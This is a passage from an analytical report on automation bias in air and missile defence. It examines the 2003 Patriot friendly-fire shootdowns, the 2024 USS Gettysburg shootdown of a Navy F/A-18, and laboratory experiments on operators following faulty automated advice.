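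Ground crew had checked the Tornado's IFF before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that did not trigger a cockpit warning. A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted military mode, would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The board listed this as a contributory factor too, although the codes would have made no difference if the power failure had disabled the whole IFF set.

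The crew had very little information in the van that could have shown them they were wrong. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a crew with a better view of the wider air operation would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. If they had held fire, the aircraft's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. But a crew that holds fire against a real anti-radiation missile may lose its radar, and possibly some of its people.

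Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The British board says about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users, says under ten seconds. An Australian Army article in The Cove gives three minutes from classification to destruction, which includes the missile's flight. The board's figure is probably the best, since Hawley mentions his only in passing while discussing ballistic missiles. In a minute, the crew could ask a question over the radio but might not get an answer if it had to come through a relay.

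The Ministry's summary does not give the firing mode, but it describes a crew who had to decide whether to engage and then launched. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed engaging a misidentified track. That description fits the Tornado much better than the F/A-18. If it does apply to the Tornado, the crew made an error of commission with a human fully in the loop.

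### The Navy F/A-18, 2 April

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders had Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a second look before each engagement. But the change also turned an order to ready the launchers, normally an order to prepare, into an order to fire whenever the system had a target.

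On the night of 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk with another F/A-18. According to UPI (2003), White had written in his last e-mail home that American Patriot missiles were one of his top concerns.

Central Command published a summary of its investigation 20 months later. As The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes it, one battery near Karbala reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the battalion command post, which recorded the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also reported a missile and judged that the battery itself was the target. The two reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". Two Patriot missiles were then fired, killing White.

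The Post writes that the command post ordered the launch, but the summary in NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a copy of an NBC report, says it ordered the battery "to launch status", after which two missiles "were launched". The summary adds that the staff violated the proper procedures for obtaining that status. Hawley explains how the order led to a launch. The tactical director at the command post said, "Bring your launchers to ready", and meant only that the batteries should prepare. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know the mode or forgot it in the rush.

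On this account, nobody decided to fire. The director could still have aborted the missiles, but White's father said they hit less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for failing to stop the engagement. Hawley calls that recommendation an obvious case of hindsight bias. Central Command's spokeswoman told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

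It is also unclear what the batteries had detected. According to Central Command, they mistook White's aircraft for a missile, and Hawley gave the same account in 2007. Ten years later he wrote that electromagnetic interference had produced a false missile track that matched no real object. The interceptor, a newer type called PAC-3 that finds its target with its own seeker at the end of its flight, searched for the missile and found the F/A-18 instead. This later version seems more likely, because it would resolve a problem the Post noted in the official summary, which did not explain how anyone could confuse an aircraft with a much faster missile. However, it rests on one person's account, written 14 years after the event.

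If the track was false, an IFF query could not have exposed the mistake, because a real missile would not have replied either. The best contrary evidence would have been another radar that detected no missile, but a second battery reported the same missile to the command post. Matching reports from two independent radars are good evidence that a missile exists, but if the same interference affected both, the second report added hardly anything. It is unclear from the public accounts whether this happened.

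### Two of eleven engagements

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Hawley and others give a friendly-fire rate of 18%, which is correct, but 11 engagements are too few to show much about how the system would perform in general. A 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 2% to 52%. Even a system that hit friendly aircraft in only 5% of its engagements would have about a one in ten chance of doing so at least twice in 11. These calculations assume that the engagements were alike and independent, but the Army changed its procedures after the first shootdown.

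The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 flights. This rate per sortie is far lower than 18% and is more relevant to a pilot, but a crew looking at a missile symbol needs to know how many such symbols are false. If the software mistook just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false missiles over 41,000 sorties, alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of the alarms would be wrong. With so much friendly traffic, even very accurate software can give a crew alarms that it should doubt.

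The 18% covers only the times when Patriot fired. It leaves out any case in which a crew recognised a false missile and held fire, so it doesn't measure how often human review worked. It also doesn't show that the Army's trust in Patriot was unfounded. The Board judged the missile defence a "substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, with eight confirmed successes and one probable.

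### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A team under Hawley spent that summer and autumn reading the boards' documents, interviewing people and watching crews train. Vane wanted to know how his branch had made the incidents almost inevitable, and did not want the incidents themselves investigated again. The team's findings are therefore good evidence about the Army but weaker evidence about what any operator was thinking.

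Hawley starts with what he calls undisciplined automation. Designers automated what they could and left the rest to operators, without working out what the rest was or whether a person could do it. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers kept looking for technical solutions but did not fully correct the problem, and the crews' training never covered it. Everyone assumed that operators would make up for the software's errors, but nobody tested whether they could.

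Patriot's apparent success in 1991 had produced a culture among its crews that Hawley sums up as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Crews believed that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Their training consisted largely of drills, which an Army board of inquiry criticised for emphasising routines over judgment. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. The board concluded that Patriot was too deadly a weapon for crews with so little training.

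Training had also prepared the crews mainly to see missiles. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports on a July 2003 Army briefing, according to which Patriot's tactical control officers had spent 12 years focusing mainly on ballistic missiles and some of the skills needed to keep track of other air traffic "have atrophied". This is the closest the Patriot evidence comes to a basis for assimilation bias, since officers who trained and deployed to stop missiles may well readily believe that they are seeing one. But no published testimony describes a Patriot operator reinterpreting a reading to fit the expected attack, as several people did on the Vincennes, and the symbol on the screen is enough to explain what the operators believed.

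Hawley had a stake in this diagnosis because he had written a paper in 1992 warning the Army against relying on automatic mode. He says a member of the Army's investigating team later told him the paper had predicted everything. However, the British board also found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the Defense Science Board found that operators were "trained to trust the system's software". The British and American investigators shared information, so their findings are not wholly independent, but nobody seems to have disputed the findings about the culture of trust.

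### Automation bias or something else?

The causes on offer apply unevenly to the two shootdowns:

| Possible cause | Tornado | F/A-18 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty classification or tracking | Criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad | Interference created a false track, on Hawley's later account |
| IFF failure | Aircraft gave no reply | No known part, and irrelevant if the track was false |
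| Poor communications | Battery had no direct link to battalion | Batteries and command post were in contact and reinforced each other's error |
| Acceptance of the machine's output | Crew fired on the classification | Command post believed the track but meant only to prepare |
| Confusion about the firing mode | None reported | Turned an order to prepare into a launch |

The software and the IFF best explain the Tornado shootdown. With narrower criteria, the symbol would probably never have appeared, and the board found that a working Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shootdown whatever the crew's attitude. The Defense Science Board also put IFF first among the general shortfalls of 2003, since Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many earlier exercises. Central Command went further and attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder, which shifts blame away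 from the people who programmed and operated the battery. But a transponder failure is foreseeable, and under the classification rules it counted as evidence of an attack.

The British board listed the routing of aircraft among eight contributory factors, which it did not rank. The approach procedures did not take into account where the Patriot batteries were or how far their missiles could reach. Instructions existed for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but a crew could not use them without knowing about the failure.

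Isolation mattered too, but it doesn't explain every case. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked a wider picture, whereas on 2 April the connection between the batteries and their command post made everyone more certain. A shared air picture helps if it brings in information from different sources, such as an Air Force controller who knows where the friendly aircraft are. The Defense Science Board found that this was largely missing in 2003. The services' radars and command systems could not reliably exchange and match their tracks, and a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

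Hawley applies the term "automation bias" to Patriot operators generally, and it fits in the broad sense of unwarranted reliance. The narrower sense requires that contrary evidence exist and that the operator be able to use it, which poorly describes the situation of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. They had a minute to decide, an IFF panel that matched the symbol, and a weak radio link. A sceptical crew might have considered how many coalition aircraft were flying, or waited a little longer, but this crew had not learned to do either, and their training had hardly covered false alarms.

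Developers and testers, rather than the crews, had usable evidence against trusting Patriot. They knew that it misclassified tracks, but the Army still fielded it with crews who believed that it did not make such mistakes. If automation bias means trusting a machine despite available evidence against it, the term fits the Army better than it fits any crew member. The last failure on 2 April was of a different kind, confusion about the system's mode. The tactical director wrongly believed the missile report, but might still have held fire if the order to prepare had not set off a launch. The standby procedure, which commanders had introduced as a safeguard, made this confusion possible.

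### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

Kahn and colleagues use the 2003 shootdowns to argue that organisations can build automation bias into their own procedures. They compare Patriot with Aegis, the Navy system aboard the Vincennes. Both can track and identify targets automatically and, if the crew allows it, fire without further human action. An Aegis crew can separately switch on the functions that query IFF, identify tracks and remove false tracks. Patriot has a single automatic identification mode, which fits Hawley's complaint that it gives operators few places to intervene.

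The larger difference is in how the two services staff and train their crews. The Army made automatic engagement the default and drilled small crews in routines. The Navy has several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, which they can do manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that IFF equipment may malfunction and tells the crew to send as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that does not reply. It also makes clear that the watch-standers bear the responsibility.

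However, the same manual tells sailors short of time to assume that a contact without a correct IFF reply is an enemy. That is close to how the Patriot software classified the Tornado. Leaving the judgment to people does not help much if their instructions contain the same rule as the program.

The comparison shows that two services can use similar automation in very different ways, but not which way is safer. It rests on three shootdowns, one of which killed 290 people under the Navy's approach. The services' jobs also differ. A ballistic missile leaves little time for a discussion among several people, and a Patriot van has no room for that many. A fair test would compare how often each service's crews, in similar traffic, caught false tracks and wrongly rejected real ones.

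### The remedies and what became of them

Hawley's team made two main recommendations in October 2004. The Army should redesign the operators' role so that people rather than the system made the firing decisions, and it should develop much more expert crews. The Army made more progress on the first recommendation than on the second.

The Air Force had already imposed a cruder remedy after a Patriot shot down the F/A-18. Patriot units could no longer fire, even in self-defence, unless Air Force controllers approved each shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for controllers to do this, so the decision more or less removed Patriot from the war. Luckily, Iraq had already fired its last missile. The Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot shots in 2017.

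In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley describes a later, better version of the standby procedure. This control, called Weapon Safe, puts the human back in the loop by requiring an operator to consent explicitly before Patriot engages a track. It should prevent a repeat of the F/A-18 launch, to which nobody had consented, but it would have done little for the Tornado, because the Patriot crew apparently did consent to that engagement.

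In cases like the Tornado, the operator needs a reason to reject the system's recommendation. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, define "positive human control" as requiring that a decision to shoot or hold fire come from conscious problem-solving rather than uncritical acceptance of that recommendation. They recommended training in two stages, first for when everything works and then for unreliable automation and unfamiliar situations. The Defense Science Board similarly called for confusing scenarios with surprises that nobody had briefed.

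The Army also tried moving the decision to a larger team, on the view that two people in a van were no longer enough. It added a fire coordination centre to the battalion command post, similar in concept to the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. In 2006 it tested the centre along with new software meant to fix many of the faults of 2003. The crews arrived badly prepared, and friendly-fire shootdowns like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent" in the test, according to Hawley. Testers rewrote test events to avoid tasks the crews could not do. The later request to release the software left the training problems largely unaddressed.

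Part of the reason was administrative. If a test exposed a hardware fault, the programme manager had to produce a plan to correct it, and an independent evaluator monitored progress. If it exposed a training fault, the evaluator could only notify the commands responsible, which did not have to reply. So the easiest way to deal with a human problem was to call it a training issue and promise to fix it later.

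Hawley's team tested better training with an operational Patriot unit, using expert instructors and deliberate practice (repeated work on specific skills with feedback), and the results were positive. According to Armed Forces Journal, Patriot units could afterwards acquire the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part. Operators also need several years of full-time work to become competent, and the personnel system moved most of them to other posts before then.

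Hawley reports that by 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added oversight to its engagement decisions and taught trainees how to query a classification. The military was also developing Mode 5, which had more modern signal processing, to replace the unreliable IFF mode, and the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, listed Patriot among the systems that use it. But training courses had not become much longer, and crews in tests still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events did not go as scripted.

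By then Hawley had become less sure that training could solve the problem. Automation leaves a supervisor with little to do for long periods and then requires an expert decision within seconds, which is the kind of work people do worst. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, likewise say that stringent training is necessary but not a complete solution. Noel Sharkey cites the Patriot shootdowns as an argument against giving operators only a veto. Hawley would keep automatic mode because, he writes, operators who insist on controlling each engagement could be overwhelmed by a large salvo of ballistic missiles. He still thinks such systems need highly expert crews, but says he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone supervising one.

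## The USS Gettysburg and the US Navy jet it shot down, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 jets returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed one jet just after its two crew members ejected, and the other missile narrowly missed the second jet. The Gettysburg's crew mistook both jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen. The ship used the same Aegis system as the Vincennes. Its IFF equipment was faulty that night, and the people relying on it did not know.

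The Navy released its heavily redacted investigation in December 2025. The 152-page report called the incident entirely avoidable, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

### The attack and the returning jets

The carrier's aircraft flew their first strike against the Houthis on the evening of 21 December. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an Indian Air Force officer's analysis of the Navy report, gives a timeline in GMT. The strike aircraft took off at 18:17, and four minutes later an E-2D radar plane reported three possible cruise missiles 175 nautical miles away. It tracked eight more threats after the strike. At 21:09 two ships each fired at an incoming missile. The strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two drones in all, according to a US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*.

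The last strike aircraft landed at 21:51, but the E-2D, some defensive fighters and some refuelling jets were still flying. Commanders had moved several strike jets to air defence during the attack. The change surprised Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded the Gettysburg, and he called his superiors to raise concerns. Air Force Times reports that observers on the Gettysburg came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed, but a refuelling jet was still returning to the carrier, followed by another jet it had recently refuelled.

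The Gettysburg's crew ran air defence for the whole strike group but had not helped plan the strike. They had a couple of printed slides from the briefing, but Shukla says these left out the plan for the defensive fighters. The investigators found that members of the watch team "did not understand the timing of the event" or the plan for aircraft to return, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

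### Faults the watch team did not know about

Link 16, a military data link that automatically shares each aircraft's position and identity, went down at about 18:00 and came back just after 21:00. The Gettysburg fired more than two hours later, so a complete outage does not explain the shootdown. But the link had been unreliable for weeks, and the investigators listed a fault in its position-and-identity messages among the ship's deficiencies.

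The IFF equipment was worse. In the week before the shootdown, the watch officer's log recorded an average of eleven failures a day in Mode 5, the encrypted military mode. Shukla adds that there were five more failures in the last five hours, and that the crew reset the equipment and did not report these failures to their superiors. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, old replies sometimes stayed on the screen, and Mode 5 replies sometimes did not appear.

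The watch changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators were unaware of the malfunction, according to The Washington Times (2025). Several sailors told investigators that the IFF often failed, but operators who knew this could still be unaware that it had failed this time.

The strike group's standing orders required every US ship to have fully working IFF, but Shukla writes that the group's staff did not know about the Gettysburg's problems. According to Air Force Times, however, the group left the problems essentially unaddressed, which suggests that someone on the staff knew something about them.

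Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, traces the problem to the Navy's engineers. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, written months before the Navy released its report and based on unnamed sources, Eyer says the Navy delivered rushed software to the ship without disclosing its faults. The software delayed Link 16 position messages, electronic-warfare reports and Mode 5 replies. A Navy officer later told reporters that the IFF problem "was not just a cruiser issue", which supports the claim that the software was faulty, but not the claim that engineers knew how serious the faults were and kept quiet.

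Other sensors were little help. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The E-2D's radar was also malfunctioning.

### Two missiles and almost five minutes

The Gettysburg detected two incoming tracks at 23:23, and its crew's displays showed them as "unknown". The decision to fire involved the officer responsible for anti-aircraft warfare, the tactical action officer and Hodges. They fired a minute or two later, in what they believed was self-defence. The first jet was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. About 40 seconds later the ship fired at the second jet, which was five nautical miles behind and at 5,000 feet.

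The strike group used "command by negation", under which a subordinate commander acts unless a superior forbids it. So the Gettysburg's crew were in the loop for the missiles, while the admiral's staff on the carrier were, in effect, on the loop for the Gettysburg.

At 23:25 the group's military lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the crew had identified as a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who was following the fight for the admiral, did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that calls to cease fire, apparently from other people, went ignored or unheard.

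Both missiles left the ship within about a minute, so most of those five minutes came too late to affect the first two jets. Only an immediate order could have prevented the second launch, and the investigators thought the admiral should have stopped it, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The later minutes still mattered because the crew had also targeted a third friendly jet, although they did not fire at it.

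Accounts differ on why the second missile missed. AP reports that the ship stopped it shortly before it would have hit. The jet's crew told investigators that they turned on their afterburners, saw the missile's motor burn out, and felt the jet shake as the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind them. Both accounts could be true, since the crew could not have seen the ship send a command. If somebody on the Gettysburg stopped the missile, they recognised the mistake within seconds of making it.

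### An expected missile and a missing reply

Assimilation bias could explain why the crew mistook an "unknown" track for a missile. The crew had spent hours defending against missiles and drones, and Business Insider reports some confusion over whether the attack had ended. Most anti-ship cruise missiles approach low over the water, so an object at 5,000 feet should have raised doubts. The investigators found "multiple data points" from which the crew should have known the jets were friendly.

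The evidence is weaker than for the Vincennes, though, because no published testimony describes an operator on the Gettysburg misreading a particular display to fit an attack. The mistaken belief that every friendly aircraft had landed is also a competing explanation. Somebody who believed that would reasonably conclude that anything flying towards the carrier was hostile, so the mistake would lie in the belief itself, which came at least partly from poor planning and communication.

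The missing IFF reply is a separate problem. How much it tells the crew depends on whether their equipment works. Suppose that a quarter of the unknown tracks on a night like this are missiles, that missiles never reply, and that friendly jets fail to reply 2% of the time when the ship's IFF is working. These numbers are invented, but they show how quickly doubt about the equipment weakens the evidence:

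| Chance that the ship's IFF is down | Chance that a track with no reply is a missile |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 94% |
| 5% | 83% |
| 20% | 61% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 100% | 25% |

If the IFF is certainly working, silence is strong evidence of a missile. If it is certainly broken, silence is no evidence either way, and the probability of a missile stays at the initial 25%. A crew that wrongly treats the IFF as certain to work will be 94% sure of a missile in both cases. With eleven failures a day, the chance of a fault at any moment may have been substantial, depending on how long each failure lasted.

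This reliance on equipment that gave no warning of a fault is close to an error of omission, since the crew failed to notice the fault. But an error of omission usually leaves people doing nothing, and this reliance helped lead the crew to fire. It is not a clear error of commission either, because Aegis showed the jets as unknown and people decided that they were missiles.

Whether it was also automation bias depends on what the crew could have known. If engineers concealed the faults, the crew's trust was misplaced but not necessarily biased, and telling operators what was broken would have helped more than telling them to be more sceptical. However, the ship's own log contained the IFF failures, and the investigators concluded that Hodges could have understood and mitigated the deficiencies. The term therefore fits this case better than that of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado,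 who had almost no usable evidence that their display was wrong.

The rules may have mattered as much as either bias. Station HYPO says that ships under attack were expected to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". Under such a rule, a missing reply counts against an aircraft even if nobody is biased, much as it did in the Patriot software.

Eyer also writes that the ship's missile system automatically queries a target before launch and will not fire if it receives a valid Mode 5 reply. If so, working IFF would have protected the jets whatever the crew expected. But this check gives no protection when the IFF is broken, because a lost reply has the same effect as no reply. The crew's expectations probably mattered too. If they had known that two friendly jets were still due back, they would have had an obvious reason to call the carrier before firing.

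### What the Navy blamed

The passages journalists have quoted from the investigation do not mention automation bias, assimilation bias or confirmation bias. The closest finding, reported in Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025), is that people up and down the chain of command relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, which is nearly the definition of automation bias.

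The investigators also blamed "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. That expectation was about the equipment, not the enemy, so it mainly supports the explanation of misplaced reliance rather than assimilation bias. The claim that the crew saw missiles because they expected them is still an inference from the circumstances. The report says more vaguely that "physiological and psychological factors" may have impaired the crew's understanding, and fatigue may have been one of them.

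Most of the causes the Navy gave concerned training and teamwork. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. Before the deployment, a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a ten-day exercise for the whole group to two days. The investigators also found a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up, and persisting, when a superior seems to be making a mistake. In their view, people across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident".

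Station HYPO gives examples of what weak backup may have looked like. One operator on the Gettysburg received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the radar coverage was reduced, but did not stop the engagement after the jet reappeared and somebody labelled it a missile. Another identified the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the report got stuck in the computer. Somebody on the carrier said over the radio that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough to be heard. These details come from Eyer's unnamed sources, though they fit the official finding well.

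The investigators blamed Hodges most. They found that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. They called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", and wrong given all the information available to him, but Hodges had a minute or two to find and combine information that investigators could study for months. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, also accepted some responsibility. He wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk accumulated in the strike group, and that an accurate assessment would have encouraged more questioning.

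U.S. Fleet Forces Command's short public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions training, backup and cohesion but not the IFF or Link 16. The Aviationist states that no mechanical failures contributed, although the same article lists the IFF malfunction. Someone who read only the summary would think that human error alone caused the shootdown.

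### Software fixes and retraining

Officials told reporters that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting faults in Aegis, including the IFF software. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives. According to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*, operators involved in the shootdown faced measures that could include losing their watch qualifications until they requalified.

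Repairing the software should make missing replies less common, but operators may then stop asking whether the IFF is working. A clear warning whenever the IFF stops processing replies would help. The officials described software repairs and training, but no such warning.

### What is left of the Navy's advantage

The Gettysburg had the kind of staffing that Kahn and colleagues contrast with the Army's. Several people worked on identification, a captain made the decision, and an admiral's staff could overrule him. The ship still fired on two friendly jets and nearly fired on a third.

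The investigators faulted people for not providing the backup on which they had trained and qualified, so a defender of the Navy's approach could argue that the crew did not follow it. That defense is partly persuasive, but a safeguard that works only when a crew is rested, well informed and used to working with the rest of the force will often be missing when it is needed.

One shootdown is also weak evidence of how often Navy practice works. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, and more than 30 US warships had taken part in the fighting. Crews may have correctly held fire on many friendly aircraft in that time, but there is no published count of those cases.

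The carrier's approach controllers had better evidence than the Gettysburg's crew. They knew about the first jet because it had checked in with them, but that information did not reach Hodges in time. Shukla argues that command by negation suits a force whose identification systems and data links all work, and that known faults call for tighter control from above. Before tightening control, the admiral's staff would have had to know that the Gettysburg's IFF kept failing.

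## Laboratory experiments and the Tomahawk missile study

Investigators of a shootdown can study only one crew and one decision, and they already know the outcome. In a laboratory, researchers can have a machine give dozens of people the same wrong advice while the correct reading is on the screen, and count how many follow the advice. They can also give other people the same task without the machine, a comparison nobody could make for the Patriot or Aegis crews.

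### Eighty students and an unreliable aid

The psychologist Linda Skitka published the best-known experiment in 1999 with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

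The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong directions for another six. The researchers told the students that it might fail in both ways, and that the gauges and map were always right. Any student who checked them therefore had the correct answer, which makes this a cleaner test of automation bias than any of the shootdowns.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
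| --- | --- | --- |
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directions followed, of six | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid made the students better overall but much worse at the events it got wrong. They missed 41% of the events it did not announce, against 3% for students who had no aid. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but the averages work out at 59%.) The reported statistics imply that this comparison included only 64 of the 80 students. Skitka doesn't explain why, but the gap is wide enough that the omission probably doesn't matter much. An organisation that looked only at overall accuracy, in the bottom row, would adopt the aid, and for many jobs that would be right. For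 a weapon, whether to adopt it depends on what happens in the twelve cases the aid gets wrong.

The students followed about 65% of the wrong directions. At that rate, a reviewer would let through about 33 of the 50 wrong targets in the invented example at the start of this report. But the students varied widely. Mary Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, writes that 39 of 40 students "almost always followed" the wrong directions. Nearly all did follow at least one, but two in five followed no more than half.

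On average, the students guessed that the aid's directions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, while those who thought it gave more wrong directions made fewer. Skitka writes that the students who found the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but this looks like a slip, because the questionnaire asked how often the aid failed.

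Professional pilots make these errors too. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers reported on pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits, who flew simulated flights that contained the same two kinds of trap. When the pilots later described their decisions, they tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Of the early experiments, this one comes closest to showing assimilation bias alongside automation bias. It also suggests that testimony after an incident can be unreliable. Several people on the Vincennes, for example, remembered a descent that no sensor recorded.

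### Choosing which Tomahawk to redirect

Cummings, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied the question in weapons control. In the early 2000s the US Navy was designing the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. According to Cummings and Guerlain's *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, a single strike might involve 128 missiles, some circling until a target appeared. If an enemy air-defence launcher revealed its position by transmitting, the operator would have to choose a missile to send to it. The missile would need enough fuel and the right warhead, and diverting it might leave its original target unhit. Each candidate missile also had a deadline for redirection.

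To plan the software, Cummings and Guerlain used a ten-level scale of automation from 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it lists all the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a human approves, which puts the human in the loop. At level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes it in time, which puts the human on the loop. At level 10 it ignores the human.

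The researchers saw little risk in letting software work out which missiles could reach the target, since this follows from fixed rules. They were less sure about letting it recommend the best missile, because an operator may know something the algorithm does not, for example that an intelligence agency expects another target to appear soon. They therefore tested recommendations on paper before anyone built the full prototype.

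Sixty-four engineering students took part, after six others had failed a quiz on the symbols. Each had about an hour and a half of training, then worked through two scenarios using a printed table that showed which missiles could reach the new target and how long remained to redirect each one. In one of the scenarios, circles beside the candidate missiles also showed how well each one fitted, with a fully black circle for the best. The students marked their choice while a classmate timed them with a stopwatch. For half of the students, intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account made the recommended missile the wrong choice. Cummings and Guerlain call this a comparison of levels 1 and 2, although a display that marks the best missile seems closer to level 4.

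The students decided significantly faster with the recommendations, and their speed did not differ significantly between right and wrong ones. Weighing a wrong recommendation against the intelligence should have slowed them down, because the two conflicted. Many of the students therefore probably did not weigh them against each other.

The results for accuracy are less clear. Students chose the right missile about as often with the recommendations as without them (p = .222). But among students using the recommendations, those given a wrong one did worse than those given a right one (p = .024).

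Cummings and Guerlain show the size of that loss only in a bar chart, without percentages. If each group had 32 students, 28 right answers in one and 20 in the other would give a p-value of about .02, so the loss may have been around 25 percentage points. Even this rough estimate is shaky, because they used McNemar's test, which is meant for paired answers, and the right and wrong recommendations went to different students.

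A bigger problem with the design is that the students with a wrong recommendation also had an extra piece of intelligence to consider, which could have made the choice harder with or without a computer. Separating the two effects would take a group given the same intelligence but no recommendation, and Cummings and Guerlain report no such comparison. They write that the accuracy results "do not establish cause and effect" but suggest that the aid induces a bias.

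Later accounts of the Tomahawk study omit this caution. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, cite Cummings's missile work simply as "evidence of automation bias", and Noel Sharkey's argument about weapons relies on the same line of research. The Tomahawk result fits a pattern that other experiments had already established, but by itself it would be weak evidence about missile operators.

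In response, the next prototype would use software to find the missiles that could reach the target, but leave the operator to choose among them without a recommendation. This gave up the gain in speed, which matters when a missile's deadline is close.

A better-controlled experiment partly supports the decision to withhold recommendations. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people make targeting decisions with software that either organised the information or recommended what to do. People decided faster when the software was right. When fairly reliable software was wrong, recommendations reduced accuracy more than organised information did. With less reliable software, both reduced accuracy. Withholding the recommendation therefore helps most when the software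 is usually right, although operators would most like to have the recommendation then.

### Not looking, or looking and deferring

The students who followed wrong directions might not have looked at the gauges, which would be weak automation bias, or might have looked and deferred to the computer anyway, which would be strong automation bias. To find out which, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which a pilot hears a bang and smells smoke. The computer reports a fire in engine 1, but the gauges show that engine 2 is failing. The students decided which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario, each stating how reliable the computer and the gauges were.

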